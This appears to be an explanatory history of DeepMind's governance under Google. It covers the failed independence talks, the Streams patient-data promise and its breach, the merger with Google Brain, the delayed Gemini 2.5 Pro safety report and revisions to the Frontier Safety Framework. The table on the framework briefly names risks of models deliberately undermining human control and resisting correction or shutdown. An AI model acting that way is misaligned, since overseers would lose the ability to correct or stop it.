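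On a video call in late April 2021, Hassabis told staff that negotiations for a more autonomous structure had ended, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Parmy Olson reported this in The Wall Street Journal on 21 May. As quoted by Slashdot, she described the decision as one of the ways large technology firms were tightening their control over AI research, and noted that Google had announced plans earlier that month to consolidate its own work on AI ethics and double the team.

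Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense given how much money Google had put into the lab. The Verge explains that DeepMind's losses were still rising and that Google could hardly get its money's worth from a non-profit.

Part of this argument is weak, because only future costs and benefits should have counted. Google could not recover the money it had already spent by keeping the lab. Alphabet could also make DeepMind's losses look larger or smaller by changing what it paid for the lab's help, since the lab's income came largely from other Alphabet companies. The Verge mentions DeepMind's work on Android's battery life and on energy use in data centres, but says the financial benefits were unclear. DeepMind said in 2016 that it had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent, but some insiders told Hodson that such boasts were overblown.

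The growing importance of AI to Google's main business gave it a better reason to refuse DeepMind independence. Google's executives had said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI. In 2015 DeepMind was mostly teaching programs to play games. By 2021 Google was building the language models that would later compete with its own search engine. An independent DeepMind, still funded by Google, might one day have licensed similar technology to a competitor or refused to license it to Google.

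Grossman and Hart's model supports Google's position, because a funder without control has as much reason to hold back as a lab's managers do. If Google had given up control, it might well have cut the budget, leaving DeepMind's leaders independent but with fewer processors. A long funding contract could have reduced the lab's risk, but only by increasing Google's, since Google would have had to pay for years of research it did not control.

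The reviewing body Hassabis had mentioned was the Advanced Technology Review Council, which The Verge describes as reportedly Google's highest review board. It differed from the nine-seat board in nearly every respect that the founders had fought over. The founders had wanted outsiders to check Google's conduct, but most of the council's members were senior Google executives, who could decide any question they agreed on without an independent vote. These executives also owed their jobs to the chief executive. Such a council may still stop a bad project, since it has access to confidential plans and its members may dislike risking the company's reputation, but it is much less likely to stop a project that the chief executive wants.

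Nobody explained what had become of the ethics board agreed as part of the sale. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy presumably meant that Hassabis could still choose the research, hire the people and run the London office. Alphabet could withdraw those freedoms whenever it chose, and the legal structure he had sought would have made that much harder.

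The failure did not break up the lab, and Hassabis stayed. Suleyman, who had worked on the plan from the start, later left Google for the venture capital firm Greylock, where Hoffman was a partner. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* mentions both the failed bid for a separate structure and staff complaints about his aggressive management style, so the bid was at most one of several reasons for his move.

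### Trust and a seat at the table

Hassabis came to think he had been asking for the wrong thing. He has said that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ..." He now puts more faith in mutual trust between the people who run a company, and in taking part in their decisions.

He had some grounds for this. In his view, the first oversight meeting had led to the creation of a competitor, and he had then spent years on designs that no one adopted. Outside board members meet a few times a year and depend on the company for information. An executive hears about a project while it is still a suggestion and can redirect it without a fight. The founders also could not have listed in 2015 all the decisions a lab would face in 2026, and someone who is present when a new question arises can respond without a rule that anticipated it.

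Events at OpenAI later supported his view. In November 2023 its non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman, who also had the funders' support, was back within a week. A nine-seat DeepMind board that voted against Alphabet could have faced similar opposition, since Alphabet would have controlled the funding and perhaps had the researchers' support too.

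Alex Turner, who resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, accepts that a board might fail under pressure, but argues that an executive trying to influence the company from inside faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives. Executives own shares in the company, are friends with the colleagues they would have to oppose, and like to think of themselves as doing good from the inside. Turner also notes that Hassabis came to favour influence from inside the company only after Google had refused him a board. This is a reason to suspect a rationalisation, but the view could still be correct, since people often learn from failed plans.

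The two men disagree mainly about how anyone could tell whether the seat gives Hassabis influence. If he privately talks Pichai out of a bad contract, no one else hears of it, and his influence will look smaller than it is. Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. But the same privacy would also hide a complete lack of influence, so employees have to judge by results. Turner argues that the Pentagon contract, which contained no binding limits on use, was a poor result for an executive whose seat was supposed to matter.

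A board does not guarantee openness either, as the secrecy around DeepMind's first one had shown. Turner wants a record that people who were not involved in the decisions can see. In April 2026 he sent Hassabis a proposal that would have left the final decision with Google's leaders, but any time they overruled a review body, a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have said so. The people most likely to resign over a broken promise would therefore have learned of it. The proposal asked for far less than Project Mario, since Google would have given up no shares or votes.

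An executive's influence within the company also lasts only as long as he wants the job and the company lets him keep it. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, and Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that no one pushed him out. Under the nine-seat design, DeepMind would still have had its three votes after he left the post.

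## DeepMind Health and the promise about patient data, 2016–2019

While Hassabis and Suleyman were negotiating for DeepMind's independence, the lab, which had started to handle hospital records, promised the British public that Google would never connect patients' records with its own services. Unlike the terms of the 2014 sale, which are still secret, this promise was public. A reorganisation tested it within three years.

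### Streams and the Royal Free agreement

In July 2015 doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of public hospitals, approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has few early symptoms. A blood test can detect it, but busy doctors may not see the result for hours. DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that sent doctors and nurses the alerts from a standard NHS formula, along with the patient's earlier results. The app used no AI, though DeepMind hoped to add some later. Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, led DeepMind's health team. *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017) reports that nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day.

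The Royal Free signed an eight-page agreement at the end of September 2015 and began transferring patient records to DeepMind that autumn. The records covered about 1.6 million patients, went back five years, and included every blood test, admission and discharge. Nobody told the patients, and when DeepMind announced the project in February 2016, it did not mention how much data it held. An investigation by *New Scientist* made that public in April.

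*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) compared the agreement with DeepMind's public statements. Julia Powles is a legal scholar, and Hodson is the journalist who later described DeepMind's ethics agreement with Google. DeepMind said it was only building an app for kidney injury, but the agreement also allowed tools for diagnosing other conditions and did not rule out AI. DeepMind also said repeatedly that the data "will never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson had no reason to think this insincere, but they found almost nothing to support it in the agreement, which Google UK Limited had signed for DeepMind's side.

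In November 2016 the hospital and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a much fuller one, which DeepMind published. Lawyers who later examined the contracts concluded that combining the records with Google's other data would have been a breach, so the promise already had some legal support.

### The regulator's finding

British hospitals may share a patient's identifiable records without asking, provided the purpose is that patient's own care. The Royal Free and DeepMind relied on this rule for everyone in the dataset. But the hospital put the rate of kidney injury at about one in six inpatients. If that rate held for the whole dataset, some 1.3 million people had their records copied for an app that would never help treat them. Powles and Hodson suggested that DeepMind could instead have fetched the histories of only those patients who had the relevant blood test.

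In June 2016, the privacy group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law. The ICO ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records, and the hospital should have been far more open with them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017) counted breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles. The ICO did not fine the hospital, and lawyers at A&O Shearman doubted that it could have justified a fine, because the law required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

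Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind made enough of the decisions to count as a joint controller. The ICO ruled against the hospital alone because it treated the Royal Free as the controller and DeepMind as its processor. This also confirmed that the hospital had the legal right to decide what happened to the records.

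Suleyman and King nevertheless accepted part of the blame. They wrote that they had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a large technology company, and had thought too little about patients.

The Royal Free then commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful. In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO reported no outstanding concerns about data protection and accepted that safety testing had required large volumes of records. This weakens the complaint that DeepMind received far too much data, but it does not excuse the failure to tell patients.

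### The independent review panel

DeepMind had announced a panel of outside reviewers in February 2016, before the press or any regulator had criticised the project. The nine members worked in fields such as medicine, technology and public policy, and elected Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, as chair. According to the panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), members signed no confidentiality agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They read the unredacted contracts and hired their own experts, from a budget of £50,000 that DeepMind let them exceed by about £9,000.

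The panel was far more open than the ethics board that Google had promised in 2014, whose members DeepMind refused to name. But it could only make recommendations, and Suleyman had chosen every member. He wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us", but Powles and Hodson thought members chosen by the company were unlikely to disagree with it fundamentally.

The first report was mostly favourable. Security testers hired by the panel found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. According to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017), the panel also wrote that, as far as it could tell, DeepMind did not share patient data with Google. This is the best independent evidence that DeepMind was keeping its promise at that point.

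The second report was tougher than Powles and Hodson had predicted. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether anyone could rely on the statement that data would never be connected to Google. A breast-screening project was already due to use Google's cloud storage, which some people might see as breaking that promise. The panel thought the storage was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain in plain language what "connected" meant.

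The reviewers then asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. They advised finding ways to make public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owner, even where the commitments had no legal force. They had recognised the problem of control rights from the contracts and the company structure, not from an actual dispute.

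They also wrote twelve principles on matters such as privacy, openness and reasonable profit, and DeepMind agreed that the panel would judge it against them every year. Under new appointment rules in the same report, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate members, but Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, would make the final decision.

### The move to Google Health

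Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) wrote in *Scaling Streams with Google* that Google's experience with products for billions of people would help turn the app into an AI assistant for "nurses and doctors everywhere". The team would stay in London under King. The three men presented the move as a success for DeepMind. It is unclear whether they or Google first proposed it.

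Powles called Streams' move to Google "trust demolition", because DeepMind had unconditionally promised never to connect identifiable health data to Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data, and that the contracts and the law restricted its use as before. In The Verge Today (2018), Powles dismissed this as a quibble over words, arguing that DeepMind had promised to keep Streams itself away from Google.

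King gave the fullest defence, in Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won't share patient data with Google 'at this stage'*. He wrote that the data belonged to the hospitals, and that neither the contracts nor the records would move to Google without their consent. But he twice limited his assurances with the words "at this stage". ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* quotes Suleyman's earlier pledge that patient data would "at no stage" be linked to Google.

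Powles was mainly comparing the move with what DeepMind had told the public, while King was explaining who had the legal power to approve it. He could be right about the contracts without answering her complaint.

The announcement also meant the end of the review panel. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, a repost of a Financial Times report, gives the explanation that the panel existed to govern a UK entity and the health unit was becoming part of a global one. This is a weak reason, because the hospitals were all in England and the Streams team was staying in London. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported another possible cause. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations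 and DeepMind's independence from Google. Google had discussed restructuring the panel before deciding to close it.

The hospitals took ten months to decide whether to move their contracts. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that five NHS trusts signed with Google Health in September 2019. They included the Royal Free and two trusts that had worked with DeepMind on medical research and did not use Streams, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals. When DeepMind announced the transfer in November 2018, it said that research projects would stay with the lab, so the transfer had since grown. A sixth trust, Yeovil, declined and told reporters that it did not need the service and that privacy was not the reason, according to Silicon UK's *Google Completes Integration of DeepMind Health*.

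### What DeepMind broke and what it kept

DeepMind had promised never to associate the data with Google's "products or services". Once the Royal Free signed with Google Health, Streams was a Google service and Google was processing the records it displayed. On any ordinary reading, this broke the literal terms of the promise. The breach came in September 2019, when the contracts moved to Google, although some critics implied that it came with the announcement the year before.

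The promise also covered Google accounts, and this part appears to have held. There is no evidence that Google ever linked patients' records to their accounts or used the records for advertising. The hospitals' contracts restricted what Google could do with the data, and the ICO also told the hospitals to check Google's conduct through audits and reports. But outsiders could less easily confirm this than before, because the panel no longer existed and, according to Medical Device Network, Google had no plans to replace it or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

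No contract required DeepMind to keep the panel, but closing it went against the spirit of what the company had told the public. DeepMind had offered the panel as a reason to trust it with the data and had accepted yearly reviews under the twelve principles. The panel closed before the next review was due, just as the change of owner it had warned about was taking place.

DeepMind kept its promise to let the hospitals decide, so Google had to wait ten months and Yeovil was able to refuse. The hospitals were outside the company, still had a use for the contracts and could say no without suing anyone. But the military ban in the 2014 sale had no one in a similar position to defend it.

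The five hospital trusts' consent gave patients limited protection, however. DeepMind had made its promise to the public, and the trusts in effect released it from that promise without asking their patients. A trust that refused might also have lost an app its staff liked. The trusts protected the data as far as their own interests and legal duties required, which was less than DeepMind had promised.

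Google did not achieve the expansion that was supposed to justify the move. Taunton and Somerset, one of the five trusts that signed, decided not to use Streams. Google Health told Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust that it planned to shut the app down, and Imperial stopped using it at the end of July 2021, according to the trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. That left the Royal Free as the last user. Google confirmed the closure in August, about a week after Business Insider reported that the company was breaking up its health division. Google had chosen to focus on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*.

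### Suleyman's departure from DeepMind

Suleyman, who had championed the health work and chosen the panel, went on leave in July 2019, two months before the contracts moved. Turner and Bergen (2019) made the leave public in August, in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, and connected it with controversy over some of his projects. Readers could easily conclude that he was being punished for the dispute over patient data. DeepMind gave no reason beyond "ten hectic years", and said the decision was mutual and that it expected him back by the end of the year, according to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave 'until end of the year'* (2019).

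Later reports gave a different explanation. In January 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after staff complained of bullying, according to The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. Suleyman apologised and said he had driven people too hard. That August, Insider reported that employees had complained for years of bullying and public humiliation. At least two cases reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021).

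These accounts rely partly on unnamed sources, but they agree with each other and with Suleyman's apology, and they explain his removal better than the data dispute does. The ICO was closing the Royal Free case the month he went on leave, so regulatory pressure was easing. The complaints are evidence of poor morale in parts of DeepMind, but they concern how one of its founders treated staff, and nothing in them suggests that Google's ownership was the cause.

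Suleyman never returned to DeepMind. In December 2019 he took a senior policy job at Google, just after losing his management duties over complaints from staff. Neither company had publicly explained his leave, so those who had complained could learn little about why Google had given him the job. He later co-founded Inflection and led its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

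## The merger with Google Brain and the turn to products, 2023–2025

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, two years after Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that talks about independence had failed. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which had to build the models behind Google's products as well as do research.

### Why Google merged its labs

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). ChatGPT used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Google had the ideas and the processors to compete, but it had split them between two labs that were building language models separately.

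In announcing the merger, Pichai gave speed as the main reason. He also wrote that the new unit would build AI "more safely and responsibly", but did not explain how the merger would help. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and make decisions more simply.

The integration had begun a little earlier, in February 2023, when Alphabet said it would stop reporting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures with less immediate prospects, and would count the lab among its corporate costs (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Alphabet said it made the change because its other businesses were now using DeepMind's technology. DeepMind's research now had commercial value, which gave Google less reason to leave the lab alone.

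### Who gained and who lost authority

Hassabis gained the most, since he now led Brain's researchers as well as his own. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research, became Google's chief scientist. Pichai called the role "elevated", but two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. He still reported to Pichai and would help lead the merged unit's first big project, the family of models that became Gemini. James Manyika, another Google executive, took over what remained of Google Research.

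Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had joined DeepMind in 2012, led the board, and five senior insiders were to choose its members. DeepMind's founders had once wanted a board on which outsiders could help overrule Alphabet. The new board's members came from Google's own teams, and its announced duties did not include deciding how Google used the technology.

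Hassabis now had more people and more influence inside Google than at any time since the sale, but he had also taken on Google's commercial deadlines, which he may not have minded. In Axios, Mallaby says the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. If that is right, his own ambition contributed to the turn to products, along with Google's demands.

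### Two research cultures

Brain had developed inside Google. Its researchers published widely but also built tools that Google's engineers used, such as TensorFlow, a software library for training neural networks. DeepMind had spent years on scientific problems such as the game of Go and protein structure, and people inside Google generally thought its work had little direct use in products.

A former employee who had worked with DeepMind's ethics team said that the lab "bought academia", hiring professors and graduates on the understanding that they would only do research. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) reports that DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

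Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a start-up, told Smith that morale was low among some of the researchers furthest from products, because the work they had joined to do was no longer the priority. He still thought the change was right and would have worried more without it. Another scientist left because he doubted that his project would survive the demand for commercial results.

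Other people left because they found Google too slow. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, found DeepMind "not innovative enough", and another founder complained that a large listed company worried too much about releasing anything imperfect. Sixteen former employees started companies in the year to November 2023, up from seven the year before. Investors were eager to fund AI start-ups, so the number would probably have risen even without the merger.

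Google workers outside DeepMind were also discontented. The day before the merger, Bloomberg reported that the rush to release AI products had demoralised employees, who said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

### The consolidations of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Google moved the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in his memo, *Building for our AI future*, that this would put the work that needed the most computing power in one place and give product teams a single point of access to the models. Google also moved some responsibility teams into the unit. Pichai ended the memo by telling employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", which gave staff less room to object to the uses of their work.

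In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, also joined Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* interprets the move as a way to speed up AI development, and perhaps to prepare for a possible break-up of Google by the US government. The merged lab now ran a consumer app, whereas DeepMind had no product when Google bought it.

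Google's models improved faster than the products that used them. In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional role of Google's chief AI architect. Pichai wrote that he wanted "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*).

The appointment formalised work that Kavukcuoglu, one of Hassabis's senior colleagues, was already doing with Google's product leaders. In his new role, he reported directly to Pichai and moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Fourteen months later, Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from Hassabis.

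### Publication and non-compete terms

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategically sensitive now faced a tougher review and a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some papers at all.

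DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field. Google also had reason to be careful about what it published, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT using the transformer, which Google had published.

Commercial secrecy explains some of the reported restrictions better than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A rival could copy a new training method, but it would gain much less from learning that Gemini had done badly on a test. Customers and safety researchers would want to know about such weaknesses, so withholding these papers is more serious for safety than withholding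 a training method.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose start-up Iris.ai makes software for scientific research, doubted that DeepMind would now be as willing to release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. She may be too pessimistic, because the embargo reportedly applied to strategic papers on generative AI, and AlphaFold did not compete with Gemini. No published account of the 2014 sale mentions a promise of free publication, so Google seems to have ended a custom rather than a contract term.

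DeepMind also used non-compete clauses, which barred employees from joining competitors for a time after they left. In Britain these lasted up to a year, depending on the employee's seniority and the importance of their projects, and DeepMind paid some people not to work during that period, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind blocks staff from joining AI rivals*. Google told Business Insider that it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests, and that its contracts matched market standards.

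The pay makes the terms less harsh, but employees worried that a year away from a fast-moving field would stall their careers. The terms also make it harder to resign, the staff's main means of holding Google to its promises, because a researcher who objects to a decision may have to give up a year of work to join a rival. California does not enforce such clauses, so researchers in Mountain View could leave more freely than their colleagues in London.

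### Longer hours and scarce processors

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came out of retirement in 2023 to work on AI. In February 2025 he recommended that Gemini employees come to the office at least every weekday (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). Fortune (2026) reports that he called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity.

This was advice, and it did not come from Hassabis. But one engineer told Nolan in 2026 that they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time, and that people burn out when managers treat every week as an emergency. Google responded that competition in AI was fierce, and cited public statements by researchers who were enthusiastic about their jobs. Those statements do not address the complaint about exhaustion, though some of Google's researchers may well be happy.

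Researchers also had to compete with products for processors. A processor serving users cannot train a new model at the same time, and in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis said that "you've also got to balance serving with training". A popular app can therefore leave fewer processors for exploratory research even if nobody decides to cut research. ITdaily reports that Gemini product teams received more resources than research teams. Pichai presented Google's central control of its computing systems as a way to allocate processors more intelligently.

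Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks the careers of AI researchers, found that in the second quarter of 2023 about twelve researchers and engineers joined Google DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about two to one, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The lab's share of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26.

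Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules contributed to the decline. But 39 per cent of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep many of their methods secret, so those people probably didn't leave in order to publish. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including higher pay, shares in companies that were about to go public, low morale and frustration at falling behind. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

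### The missing model card

A model card is a document in which a developer describes what an AI model can do, how the developer tested it, and its known limitations and risks. Google was among the first to propose them, in 2019, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025).

Google later publicly promised to report this kind of information. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any existing one, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities when it could disclose them responsibly. It accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 that October. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also required companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in testing.

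Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model when it came out, but it had no card.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model to the public as "experimental" |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson says that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short card without results from dangerous-capability tests |
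| 28 April | 34 | Google publishes a longer document with those results |
| 29 August | 157 | UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for dangerous capabilities, among its evaluations, but gave no results from it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished testing or was withholding the results until the full release. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a detailed report once the final version of the model was available to everyone (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

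Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, gives some support to Bankston's first suspicion. According to the card, tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that the new one was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. The April card had described a range of evaluations "held prior to release", a phrase the May version omits. The omission could be ordinary editing, and Google had certainly done some testing before release. But neither card shows that Google had completed the dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself before the public could use it.

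The August letter came from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Sixty members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed it when the press reported it, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its maker calls it. They asked Google DeepMind to adopt that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

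*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) includes the company's reply that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The company also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. This answered a question about government testing that Google had avoided in April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked it for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. But Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it publicly, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

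Google's best defence is that its pledges set no deadline for a report. But they made no exception for models labelled "experimental", and a late report is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on a model that is already available. On balance, Google acted against the purpose of its commitments, but whether it violated their wording depends on how much delay they allowed.

OpenAI, too, released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, and it published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model. No larger firm had bought OpenAI, so pressure to release models quickly can weaken disclosure without an acquisition. Google's timing later improved, though there is no proof that the letter caused this. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out.

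### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. It defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. A model reaches one such level if it could substantially help a person with few resources cause mass casualties with a biological or similar weapon.

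Google tests its models periodically, so it sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. To take invented numbers, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking problems, and scores rise by at most 15 points between tests. The alert threshold then has to be 45 per cent, because a model that scores 50 could be followed by one that scores above 60 before the next test. The method depends on fairly smooth progress, since a sudden jump could take a model past both thresholds at once.

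The framework worked as designed in one respect with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test of autonomous hacking, the version released in March solved 75 of 76 easy problems, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached any critical level but had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. It said it would test more often and speed up work on protections.

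Google has revised the framework since 2024, adding risks and loosening some of its terms:

| Version | What it covered or added | What it loosened or left open |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research | The choice of protections, which Google left largely to later decisions |
| February 2025 | Deceptive alignment, in which a model might deliberately undermine human control; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; recommended security for each critical level | Adoption of the protections, which could now depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
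| September 2025 | Harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour; wider treatment of models that resist correction or shutdown; safety reviews for some large internal uses | Enforcement, which remained with Google |

Google introduced the condition about other developers in the same month that it rewrote its AI Principles. The condition has some logic, since one careful company cannot protect the public from a dangerous capability that its competitors release anyway. But it also lets the least careful developer influence how much protection Google provides, and it weakens the promise as competition grows.

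The schedule for testing also became vaguer. In the first version, Google aimed to repeat the tests with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training on a finished model. By May 2025, it described only "a regular cadence" and extra tests after exceptional jumps in capability. This gave its staff more flexibility but made it harder for outsiders to notice a missed test.

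Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided whether to release it. Outside testers could advise, but the framework did not give them or anyone else outside Google the power to block a model's release.

### What Google's resources made possible

Computing power was the clearest benefit of belonging to Google. According to Smith, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that Google would have five times OpenAI's capacity by the end of that year and twenty times by the end of 2024.

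The merger also allowed Google to catch up with its rivals, as intended. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed rival models and led OpenAI to declare a "code red", almost exactly three years after ChatGPT had led Google to do the same. The lead was brief. Nolan reports that by August 2026 Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritise coding the previous summer. Still, Google might not have caught up if the two labs had stayed separate.

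Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used. But DeepMind had built the system by 2020, when it was still a separate lab with little pressure to make products. The prize is therefore evidence for the value of combining Google's money with DeepMind's earlier freedom, not for the value of the merger.

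The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers named on the AlphaFold2 paper over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to scientific work such as genomics and nuclear fusion. By August, 13 of the 29 named authors had left the company, according to Nolan. Jumper had gone to Anthropic in June.

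## The promise not to build weapons, 2018 to April 2026

After the 2023 merger, Google DeepMind built the Gemini models and Google's cloud division sold them to governments as well as companies. This put pressure on the lab's oldest safety commitment, the ban on military and intelligence use that DeepMind's founders had negotiated in 2014. Google had since published its own rules on military AI, which applied to all its teams but prohibited much less.

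### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones to help choose targets. Google worked on it under contract. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published the first version of its AI Principles.

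The text Google published listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and then the applications the company would not pursue. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

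These rules still allowed much military work. Google said it would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The 2014 condition, as Hassabis has described it, would have kept DeepMind's technology out of most of that. Google could perhaps have defended even Maven under the new wording, since it was debatable whether injury is the principal purpose of software that sorts drone footage.

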